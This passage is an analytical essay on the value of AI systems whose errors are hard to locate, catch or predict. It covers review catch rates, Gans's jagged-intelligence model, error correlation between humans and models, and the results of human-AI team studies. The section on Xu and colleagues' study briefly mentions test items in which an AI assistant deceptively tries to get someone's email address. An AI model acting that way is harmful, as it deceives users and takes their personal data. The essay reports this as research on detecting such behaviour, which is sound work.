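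Large language models make the problem worse because people use them for almost anything. Grote and colleagues ask how anyone can precisely estimate such a model's accuracy when its uses have no clear bounds. A user who asks an unusual tax question can seldom say which population of test cases it belongs to. She has to guess how accurate the model will be from how it does on other things, and a bizarre error should make her doubt that kind of guess.

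## The view that errors nobody can locate or catch make a machine worth less

In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders argue that institutions have become very good at correcting human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who do the same task for too long start to make mistakes. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before an operation so that the surgeon cuts the right one, and count the instruments afterwards in case one is still inside. Institutions can correct these mistakes because it is fairly easy to guess when a person will make one. People make more mistakes when they are tired, for example, and they often say so when they don't know something. Schneier and Sanders think that language models give no such clues, so their mistakes would get past checks designed for human ones.

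The "weirdness" that they say sets machine mistakes apart does little harm by itself. A business owner will notice at once if an adviser says that a quarter has four months, but she may never find out if he applies last year's mileage rate, which is an ordinary human mistake. On this view, a machine is worth less if she can't tell beforehand which of its answers will be wrong and can't recognise the wrong ones when she sees them. The same would be true of a human adviser whose mistakes were hard to find.

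Some of the old checks catch mistakes by both people and machines. An instrument count will find a clamp left behind by a robot, and double-entry bookkeeping will expose many wrong entries made by software. Rotating dealers prevents mistakes caused by fatigue, so it does nothing for a machine. Schneier and Sanders also concede that some machine errors are more like human errors than they seem. For example, language models change their answers when a question is reworded, as do people in opinion polls. Some new checks suit only machines. A machine can be asked the same question many times in different words and its answers combined, but few people would put up with this. The disadvantage therefore depends on which checks are in place, and it may shrink as people invent better ones.

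### Locating errors

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much it can be worth to know where errors fall. A user gains 4 when she accepts a right answer, loses 16 when she accepts a wrong one, and gets 0 when she refuses the answer. (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used these payoffs, in cents, to study whether people can learn where a machine errs.) If she accepts every answer from a machine with accuracy a, she can expect to gain

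4a − 16(1 − a) = 20a − 16

per case, which is positive only if the machine is right more than 80% of the time.

One machine is 85% accurate, and its errors are scattered so that she can't tell which answers to doubt. She accepts them all and gains 1.0 per case. Another machine is 75% accurate, but she can recognise the cases it gets wrong. She refuses those, accepts the rest, and gains 0.75 × 4 = 3.0 per case. If she accepted all its answers, she would lose 1.0 per case, so the machine is useful to her only because she knows where it fails. A machine with scattered errors would have to be 95% accurate to be worth as much.

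She doesn't need to recognise every error. If she spots half of the less accurate machine's errors and never refuses a right answer, she gains 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, the same as with the other machine. If she refuses a tenth of the right answers, she must spot 57.5% of the errors to gain the same 1.0.

The result depends more on what happens when she refuses. In the illustration, she loses nothing by refusing, as when she can look up the answer herself. If she lost 8 with each refusal, the less accurate machine would yield only 3.0 − 0.25 × 8 = 1.0 and would no longer have an advantage. A patient who needs a diagnosis tonight may be in that position.

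Someone who thinks that only the track record counts can accept all of this. The 75% machine has a perfect record on the answers the user accepts, and the user's earnings depend on the record of the whole arrangement. It would be a mistake to compare the machines' raw scores when the user is free to choose among their answers. The participants in the 2015 experiments had no such freedom, so being able to locate the model's errors would not have helped them, and this argument can't excuse their choices.

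### Catching errors

A reviewer may notice an error afterwards even when nobody could say in advance where it would fall. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives the probability that the final output is right as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the probability that the machine errs and q is the probability that a person catches and corrects an error.

In a second invented illustration, a machine errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches a fifth of its errors, so 4% of cases reach the customer with an error. A human errs in 10% of cases, but the reviewer catches 70% of those errors because they are the kind she has learned to look for, which leaves errors in 3% of cases. The machine makes half as many errors as the human, but a third more reach the customer.

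In general, the machine does worse after review if

p_M(1 − c_M) > p_H(1 − c_H),

where p is the error rate and c the catch rate for the machine (M) and the human (H). With these catch rates, the machine's error rate would have to fall to 0.03 / 0.8 = 3.75% for it to draw level. The reviewer could also close the gap by catching 40% of the machine's errors instead of 20%.

When a false alarm leads the reviewer to recheck a right answer, she wastes only time if she keeps it, but she adds an error if she replaces it with a wrong one. The table shows the share of wrong answers that remain if she makes none of the right answers wrong, and if she makes a tenth of them wrong.

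| Arrangement | No right answers spoiled | A tenth of right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5% | 5% |
| Machine with reviewer | 4% | 13.5% |
| Human alone | 10% | 10% |
| Human with reviewer | 3% | 12% |

In the last column, the machine with no reviewer does best. If the reviewer changes more than about 2.2% of right answers to wrong ones, the human with a reviewer does worse than the machine alone. The argument from catching errors therefore holds only if the reviewer rarely makes this mistake.

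Measured catch rates vary with the task. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At a 44% catch rate, the machine in the illustration would leave 2.8% of cases wrong, slightly fewer than the human would. But the comparison also depends on how often the same experts would catch a colleague's mistakes.

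Reviewers may miss a machine's errors even on easy cases, contrary to what one commenter suggested in the forum thread on the 2015 paper. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies in which an algorithm struggled with some routine patients whom nurses assessed easily when working alone. When nurses saw misleading predictions for those same patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. The researchers thought the prediction had changed how the nurses looked at the patient, not that the nurses were being lazy. If so, a reviewer's skill at a task is a poor guide to how often she will catch the machine's errors, because she may lose that skill when she sees the machine's answer.

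### Checking a better machine

Both catch rates in the illustration are fixed, but a sensible reviewer will check less as a machine improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who receives a draft that contains a defect with probability q. A defect takes her κ minutes on average to find, and the chance that she has found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). A defect she finds takes R minutes to repair, and one she misses takes c minutes of somebody's time later.

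The worker should stop checking when one more minute would save less than a minute in later costs. This happens when the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered defect has fallen to

q† = κ / (c − R).

A worse draft takes longer to reach this point, but the point is the same. So as long as q is above q†, a worker who checks optimally lets defects through at the rate q†, however good the machine is. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. If the machine's error rate halves from 10% to 5%, she saves about three and a half minutes of checking per draft and lets through as many defects as before.

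This makes the difficulty of finding errors more important than it first seemed. Suppose 10% of human drafts contain defects that take five minutes to find, while 5% of machine drafts contain defects that take fifteen minutes because the worker doesn't know where to look. By Lijo's formulas, a defect will get past her in 0.85% of human drafts and 2.5% of machine drafts. Checking, repair and later damage come to about 18 minutes for a human draft and 26 for a machine draft. Hard-to-find errors therefore lower the machine's value here, but it is still the better choice if it saves at least eight minutes of writing per draft, which it may well do.

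In the same model, uncertainty about the error rate is a reason to lean towards caution. In the example, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per draft if the true rate is above about 8.5%, while one who overestimates it by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%, and so that checking was no longer worthwhile, a worker would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding a defect.

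People are unlikely to check as well as this ideal worker. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so a very accurate machine's errors may be harder to catch because they are rare. Pay makes the problem worse. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if a reviewer's pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the cost of getting her to make any effort grows without limit as the machine improves. Suppose checking one answer costs her $1 of effort and always reveals an error. If the machine errs 5% of the time, she needs a bonus of at least $20 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If it errs 1% of the time, she needs at least $100, because she would earn the bonus 99 times out of 100 without checking.

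These effects would also arise with a very careful human colleague, so they are not a reason to prefer people to machines. But they do suggest that making a machine more accurate will often improve the finished work by a smaller amount. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a related result by Guan and colleagues, who show that the machine that is most accurate on its own may not produce the best results once people respond to it. The gap may widen. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.

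### Gans's model

The bridge with 2-metre and 8-metre spans comes from a model in which Gans calculates how much a user loses by not knowing where a machine is weak. Each task is a point on a line, and its correct answer is a number. The answers vary randomly along the line, and the difference between the answers to two tasks a distance d apart has variance d. Similar tasks therefore tend to have similar answers.

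The machine has the correct answer at certain points, which are the pylons of the bridge. They lie at random along the line, with an average of λ per unit of length. For any task between two pylons, the machine draws a straight line between the two answers it has. At a distance s into a gap of length X, its expected squared error is

σ² = s(X − s) / X.

The error is zero at both ends of the gap, X/4 in the middle, and X/6 on average. So it averages 1/3 on the short spans of the bridge and 4/3 on the long ones.

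Using the machine for a task is worth 1 − σ²/q to the user, and not using it is worth 0. Here q is the largest expected error she can tolerate before she is better off without the machine. It is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check, and low when a lot is at stake.

A blind user, as Gans calls her, knows the machine's average error but not its error on the task in front of her, so she must use it for everything or for nothing. The average gap between randomly placed pylons is 1/λ. But her tasks fall more often in long gaps, because long gaps take up more of the line, and the gap around a typical task is 2/λ long. (The same effect turns the engineer's 5 metres into the walker's 6.8.) Dividing by six gives an expected error of 1/(3λ), so she should adopt the machine only if

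q ≥ 1/(3λ).

On the bridge, a walker who can tolerate an average span of 6 metres has q = 1. How much he gains or loses from the same machine depends on what he can see of its errors. If he uses the whole bridge blindly, he loses 0.13 per metre. If he can see which spans are short and uses only those, he gains 0.13. If he can see the error at every point, he also uses a little over a metre at each end of the long spans, which raises his gain to 0.24.

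In the version with random pylons, everything depends on a single ratio, R = 3λq, which is the user's tolerance divided by the machine's average error. Gans's formulas give the following values per task:

| R | Using the machine for every task | Using it only where it is reliable enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At R = 0.5, a blind user should not use the machine, while a user who can see its weak spots can still benefit from it. At R = 1, the machine is worthless to the blind user but worth about a third of a perfect answer to the user who can see its weak spots. At R = 5, knowing where the errors fall adds only about 0.0005. Gans concludes that mandatory checking is most valuable when a machine is almost good enough to use blindly. The same table is evidence against a large discount for a machine that is comfortably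 good enough, even if its remaining errors cannot be located.

Gans treats progress in AI as an increase in λ. Doubling the number of pylons on the bridge shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. With random pylons, too, the average error halves, but the typical task still lies in a gap twice the average length. Gans takes this to explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores improve. Users may still have reason to discount less as λ rises, because doubling λ also doubles R, and the table shows that the loss from being blind falls quickly as R rises.

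### How much the model assumes

In the model, a benchmark understates a user's average error by half only if it tests every gap equally, whatever its length. Gans says the discrepancy disappears if the test samples tasks as users meet them. Whether real benchmarks resemble the first kind of test is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model. The retitled version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), makes the more careful claim that an organisation's losses exceed those on the benchmark exactly when the tasks it uses the system for most are the ones the system handles worst. An organisation that mostly uses the system for what it does well will have smaller losses than the benchmark indicates, and should rely on the system more than the score suggests.

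The claim that unevenness survives progress also depends on the assumption that new knowledge lands at random. A developer who looked for weak spots could do much better. Gans calculates that the benefit of a new pylon in the middle of a gap grows with the square of the gap's length, so a pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span does sixteen times as much good as one in a 2-metre span. If developers put most of their effort into the long spans, relative unevenness would fall. Morris and colleagues propose ways of measuring jaggedness, and measurements over several generations of models would show whether it is persisting or falling.

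Other simplifications make the machine look more reliable than a real one may be. Its errors come only from distance from a pylon. It is always right at a pylon, nearly right just beside one, and elsewhere makes the best guess its information allows. Gans sets out to explain machines that answer one question well and then fail when the wording changes slightly, but in the model a small step away from a pylon can only add a small expected error. The model also leaves out machines that have learned the wrong method, like the classifier that looked for snow. A user who could see all the pylons would know exactly where the model's machine is safe, but a real machine might still make errors that user didn't expect.

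Gans also assumes that an updated machine is never worse than the old one on any task. He says that if updates could make the machine worse at some tasks, users might be right to adopt them slowly. Real updates sometimes introduce errors on cases the previous version got right. The restriction to a single line seems less serious. Gans shows that users are still more likely to land in the large empty regions when the space has more dimensions, although the exact factor of two may not hold.

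### Four costs of unpredictability

Unpredictable errors can harm a user in four ways, each depending on her circumstances. First, she may lose the ability to choose which answers to accept. In the first illustration, that choice was worth 2.0 per case (3.0 versus 1.0), even though the machine with scattered errors was more accurate. The choice is worth nothing if she has to accept every answer, or if rejecting an answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one.

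She may also lose the benefit of correction. This happens only if somebody reviews the answers and catches a smaller share of the machine's errors than of the human's. If the reviewer catches the same share of both, the judge that makes fewer errors will also have fewer left after review. The loss does not arise when software runs thousands of times a second and nobody checks the results.

A third problem arises when the machine's test score misstates the risk she faces. Reuel, Kochenderfer and Koyejo (2026) note that benchmarks usually give every item equal weight when averaging scores. If a machine errs mostly on a kind of case that she meets often but the benchmark rarely includes, its score will understate her risk. The strange errors discussed earlier, such as labelling a husky as a wolf, are evidence that the machine's score may not carry over to other photos.

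Errors that really are scattered at random don't have this drawback. The scattershot adviser's score applies to whatever mix of questions the owner has, while the cautious adviser's score changes with the mix. The worst case is a machine whose errors form clusters that nobody has found, because its score may mislead her and she can't avoid the clusters. Researchers have tested whether real machines' errors are scattered or clustered, and the answer affects which of these drawbacks a user should worry about.

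The last problem affects people who cannot afford a large loss. The scattershot adviser's one $4,550 error might bankrupt a business with $4,000 in the bank, and if the owner can't tell which question the adviser will get wrong, she can't set that question aside or insure against the error. Gans extends the model to cover such people by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the error. A machine with a lower average error but more very large errors can then go from being the better choice to the worse one as the stakes rise.

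Spreading the risk helps only if the errors are independent. If each of 10,000 answers has a separate 10% chance of a $500 error, the expected loss is $500,000 and the standard deviation is only $15,000. One hidden fault that affects thousands of answers at once would not average out.

If none of these costs applies, unpredictability is no reason to value a machine less. For example, a parcel company might have to choose between two sorting machines. One sends 2% of parcels to the wrong depot, always because the label is handwritten. The other missends 1.5%, and nobody can say which or why. Both rates come from a trial on an ordinary week's post. The company can't remove the handwritten parcels beforehand, no one checks parcels before they leave, and each missent parcel costs $5 to redirect. Per thousand parcels, errors cost the company $100 with the predictable machine and $75 with the unpredictable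 one. The manager may find the unpredictable errors more annoying, but choosing the other machine to avoid them would cost an extra $25 per thousand parcels. If a clerk could remove the handwritten parcels for less than $75 per thousand parcels sorted, the predictable machine would be cheaper.

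## The view that different errors are a reason to use both

The parcel company could buy only one machine, but the business owner with the hundred tax questions can consult both of her advisers. She can follow the cautious adviser whenever it is sure and take the ten hardest questions to the scattershot adviser, which gets nine of them right. She then gets 99 answers right, while neither adviser alone gets more than 90. A second cautious adviser would not help, because it would miss the same ten questions.

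On this view, a machine is more useful as a second opinion if its errors differ from the user's. The aim is complementarity, meaning a person and a machine together do better than either would alone.

### Averaging two forecasts

The argument is easiest to prove for numerical forecasts. Suppose a person and a machine both forecast next year's sales, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Their errors, e₁ and e₂, have the same variance v, which is the average squared error. The correlation r between the errors is 1 if the two always miss by the same amount in the same direction, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low. The average of the two forecasts has an error of (e₁ + e₂)/2, and the variance of that error is

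(v + v + 2rv) / 4 = v(1 + r) / 2.

If v is 100, averaging two forecasts leaves a variance of 90 when r is 0.8 and 60 when r is 0.2. Adding more forecasters of the same kind doesn't make up the difference. The average of n forecasts whose errors all correlate at r has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which stays above rv however large n is, so even a thousand forecasts with errors correlated at 0.8 leave a variance above 80.

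A machine with unfamiliar errors can be much less accurate than another forecaster and just as useful to average with. Suppose a person's error variance is 100. If the machine's errors correlate with hers at 0.2, its error variance can rise to about 203 before their average is as inaccurate as the average of her forecast and one from an equally good forecaster whose errors correlate with hers at 0.8.

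Now suppose the machine is the better forecaster, with a variance of 100 against her 150. If r is 0.2, her best choice is to give the machine's forecast 62% of the weight and her own 38%, which reduces the variance to about 72. If r is 0.8, the best weight for the machine is 96%, and including her own forecast lowers the variance by only about 0.1. A plain average would then have a variance of 111, which is worse than using the machine alone.

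So a person can have good reason to follow a better machine only part of the way, and the reason is stronger when its errors are unlike hers. This is a kind of discounting that someone who cares only about the track record should accept, since it lowers the average error. But it gives her no reason to put the machine's forecast aside and use only her own, which is what many participants in the 2015 experiments did. (The rules did not let them average.)

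### How alike the errors are

One reason a machine may make the same errors as its user is that both work from the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is only 6.5%. If the doctor and the machine use independent evidence and both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%. But if the machine has read the same X-ray and merely repeats the doctor's reading, the chance remains 6.5%.

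A doctor who mistakes the repetition for confirmation may treat a patient who is probably healthy. Amin and colleagues show that people who count shared evidence twice in this way can make worse decisions with an informative machine than without it. They also argue that the overlap between a person's evidence and a machine's depends mainly on the field, because a better model picks up facts the person already knows and facts new to them in about the same proportion as before. Like Gans's bridge, this conclusion follows from the assumption that new knowledge arrives at random.

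The best-known measurement of the overlap comes from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022). The researchers applied four levels of distortion to 1,200 photos and had 145 people sort them into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. Five neural networks sorted the same images. The researchers then combined the answers in pairs with a statistical model that accounted for each judge's confidence. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

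They asked when a person and a machine would do better than both two people and two machines. Skill here means how strongly a judge's scores favour the right category, relative to the noise in them. If all the judges are equally skilled, the factor (1 + r)/2 applies here too, so the mixed pair does better as long as its correlation is lower than that of both other pairs. If skills differ, its correlation must be lower still. The table applies their formula with correlations of 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two machines, the values they used for their own predictions.

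| Correlation between person and machine | Machine's skill, as a multiple of the person's, at which the mixed pair wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 to 2.43 |
| 0.33 | 0.79 to 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 to 1.08 |

At 0.33, which is close to what they measured, a machine somewhat worse than a person is still a better partner for them than another person. At 0.6, the person and the machine have to be almost equally good. So as machines outperform people by a wider margin, the case for pairing them weakens unless their errors are very different.

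The formula also assumes that whoever combines the answers knows how good each judge is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, drop that assumption. They consider a forecaster who knows how her forecasts relate to the machine's, but knows only a minimum for how closely the machine's forecasts relate to the truth. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can give the machine a small weight and be certain of improving on her own forecasts. If the errors are positively correlated, she can be certain of improving only when her own errors are large enough, or that minimum is high enough, to outweigh the correlation.

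They then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The errors are probably less alike than the first figure suggests. If the event in a yes-or-no question happens, forecasts of 60% and 70% are both too low, so forecasters who reason quite differently still err in the same direction. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the models' errors differ from people's. Only one, which asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, made the correlation negative (−0.34). Combining the forecasts from that prompt with the human ones reduced the squared error by about 6%.

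The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written case descriptions. Each model suggested five diagnoses per case, and all five were wrong in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, an individual physician named the right diagnosis, most often as a first choice. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did. Adding a physician to a model also helped, even though most of the models were better than the average physician. The study used older models, such as GPT-4, so physicians may be able to correct a smaller share of a current model's errors.

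### Choosing between two answers

Steyvers and colleagues used a formula to combine the answers, as did Zöller and colleagues. A person with two answers usually has to choose one. The owner can average two sales forecasts, but she cannot average "deductible" and "not deductible".

Suppose she can't tell when the cautious adviser is unsure. Both advisers are right on 81 of the hundred questions and both are wrong on one. On the other 18, only one of them is right, and each is right on nine. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she will get 90 right on average, the same as listening to only one of them. Because their errors differ, she could score as high as 99, but she can average more than 90 only if she has some ability to tell which adviser is right.

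If the machine is better than the person, she needs to be better at telling which of them is right when they disagree. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the machine gets 93 right and she gets 90, and both get the same one wrong. They disagree on 15, and the machine is right on nine of those. She has to pick the right answer on at least ten of the 15 to do better than someone who always follows the machine. Grove and Meehl used this arithmetic against clinicians who overrule a formula.

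The accuracy of a person's decisions depends less on how often she follows the machine than on when she does. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, work through a case in which the machine is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time. With twelve yes-or-no loan decisions, she follows eight of its recommendations and reverses four. She gets all twelve decisions right if the four she reverses were wrong, but only four right if they were correct.

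In experiments, people have not chosen especially well. The standard summary, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the better judge, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

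Two tasks from one of those studies show the pattern. An AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people working alone scored 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers scored 69%. On photos of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That would fit the figures, but they did not test it. Their analysis also doesn't measure how much people's errors differed from the machine's, so it can't show whether people failed to use good second opinions or received few of them.

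In a follow-up to the meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) attribute its result to the design of the experiments. Only ten of the 74 papers it covered told participants in any condition whether their answers had been right. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the combination did 0.12 standard deviations better with this feedback and 0.17 worse without it. The explanation is plausible but so far tentative, because neither figure is clearly different from zero and no study had directly compared people with and without feedback.

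*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to separating a lack of useful differences from a failure to use them. The researchers took questions from nine existing test sets, covering expert knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question twenty times, and its most frequent answer counted as the AI's. At least three people from a pool of 420 also answered each question. The researchers dropped one test set that the model had nearly mastered. They used some of the remaining questions to set rules, based on how confident each side was, for when to go with the people's answer, and tested those rules on the other 952 questions.

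On those questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule would have gained only about nine points. The best rule gained much less than that because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

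The researchers also tested whether people could do the sorting themselves. They selected questions on which the model was least confident and showed new participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions used for the results, participants were only somewhat more likely to adopt the AI's suggestion when the model was right (77%) than when it was wrong (61%). Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the AI.

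Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. That seems a little harsh, because seeing the suggestions did not make people less accurate, even on questions the model got wrong. Their accuracy on those questions was 24.6% with the suggestions and 19.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The second answer shown was sometimes correct. Still, about two-thirds of the overall gain came on questions the model got right, and only that part is too large to attribute to chance. A person who accepts a machine's right answers but never corrects its mistakes can't do better than the machine, however different her own errors are.

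The disagreements did follow some patterns. In the fact-finding set, all twelve questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed just one simple lookup, such as finding an actor's oldest film, while the AI did better on questions that chained several facts together. In one of the deception sets, people noticed an assistant trying to get someone's email address, and the AI detected suspicious links. A rule based on the type of question might therefore do better than one based on confidence. But Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the questions afterwards, and there were few of them. Their participants were also not experts. A chemist would presumably correct the model's chemistry more often, though a stronger model would make fewer errors for her to correct.

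### Errors that machines share

If the owner doubts her AI adviser, the cheapest second opinion is another AI. Another copy of the same model is a poor choice because it has the same systematic faults. A model from a different company seems more promising, but it may get the same questions wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*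 (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract many people as well as many models, and a question with a faulty answer key will make every good model appear wrong in the same way. The cause makes little difference to the owner, since two models that make the same mistake will confirm each other's answer either way. A model's confidence does little to reveal these shared mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an OpenAI model and three of Anthropic's Claude models answered the same 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and the wrong answers that the two companies' models shared tended to be ones they gave consistently. The sample is small, but a user would feel safest trusting answers like these, which are consistent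 and shared by different companies' models.

Taking a vote among many models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, and the paper attributes the gap between that figure and the vote's accuracy to correlated errors. This probably overstates their effect. If each question had four options, fifteen people guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Weak models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy. Still, the vote did worse than the best model, which is a reason not to treat fifteen models as fifteen independent opinions.

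Shared errors also affect people who never consult a machine. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a set of twenty, about 20% of applicants got none. If every firm used the same model for the same kind of job, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same people. Many of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and twenty careful human recruiters would have rejected those applicants too. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one recruiter may still get an interview at another firm, while firms that share a model will all wrongly reject the same applicant.

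## Are machine errors harder to predict than human errors?

If twenty firms use the same model and all wrongly reject the same applicant, the error is easy to predict, because anyone who has seen one rejection can foresee the other nineteen. But people who worry about machine errors usually worry that they are hard to predict. Schneier and Sanders, for example, thought that human mistakes cluster where we expect them, while language models' mistakes are scattered. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by measuring whether machines fail more often on tasks that people find hard, whether they fail on the same items as people, and whether they give the same result when given the same input again.

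### Three measurements

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examines difficulty concordance, the extent to which a machine fails more often on tasks that people find harder. Suppose a business owner has a hundred tax questions, fifty that most people find easy and fifty that most people find hard. If an adviser misses one easy question and nine hard ones, she can concentrate her checking on the hard half. If it misses five of each, its accuracy is still 90%, but she can't use difficulty to decide which answers to check. An adviser that never misses an easy question would be best, because she could stop checking its answers to those.

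Error consistency compares two judges item by item. Two judges who are usually right will agree on most items by chance, so Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for that agreement. Let p₁ and p₂ be the judges' accuracies. If their errors are unrelated, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong should be about

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If the share actually observed is c_obs, their error consistency is

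κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two judges who each get 80 out of 100 items right should agree on 68 items by chance. The table shows how κ depends on the number of errors they share.

| Shared errors, out of 20 each | Items on which they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 12 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

The cautious and scattershot advisers each miss ten questions, only one of which they both miss, so their κ is 0. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) proves that, for a machine compared with a group of people, κ is a rescaled covariance between the machine's results and the share of people who get each item right. κ is therefore closely related to difficulty concordance, and both are low when a machine often fails on items that most people get right.

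Measuring how much a program's output varies from run to run doesn't require a human judge. On the consistency scale that Rabanser and colleagues use, a program that approves the same expense claim in seven of ten runs scores only 0.16.

A machine can fail where people don't and still be easy to predict, like the parcel sorter that fails on handwritten labels. A low κ shows only that people can't predict the machine's errors from what they would find hard themselves.

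### Image classifiers

In early results, machines' errors looked very different from people's. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 neural networks with data from ten people, who had seen each image for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. They measured agreement in errors beyond chance with a statistic called κ. On 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. A network from 2012 matched people's errors slightly better than either of these. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or on the images with conflicting shapes and textures.

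The images were odd because comparing errors requires items that people and networks both sometimes get wrong. Both got about 96% of ordinary photos right, which leaves few errors to compare.

Later work has confirmed the gap, though it looks less stark. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) adds confidence intervals to results from the same line of research. People still agree with each other more than models agree with them, but the data are too uncertain to show which models come closest. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and newer vision models. People also differ from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, a study of how people and models group visual elements, κ averaged 0.49 across 45 pairs of people but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The tasks differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, someone who predicts errors from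 her own sense of difficulty may do about as badly with some people as with a machine.

### Language models on easy and hard tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 language models, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing tasks. They rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, an estimate of the percentage of ordinary people who would fail it. Models nearly always did worse as difficulty rose, so human difficulty helped predict their errors, but they still failed some easy items. Models that could add numbers with more than fifty digits might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed when the user typed the same sum with a plus sign. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard items. Science was the one clear exception, with GPT-4 almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

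The newer models also declined to answer far less often, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. When the researchers asked people to check models' answers, the checkers missed few errors on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify. Elsewhere, they accepted so many wrong answers that no level of difficulty could count as safe.

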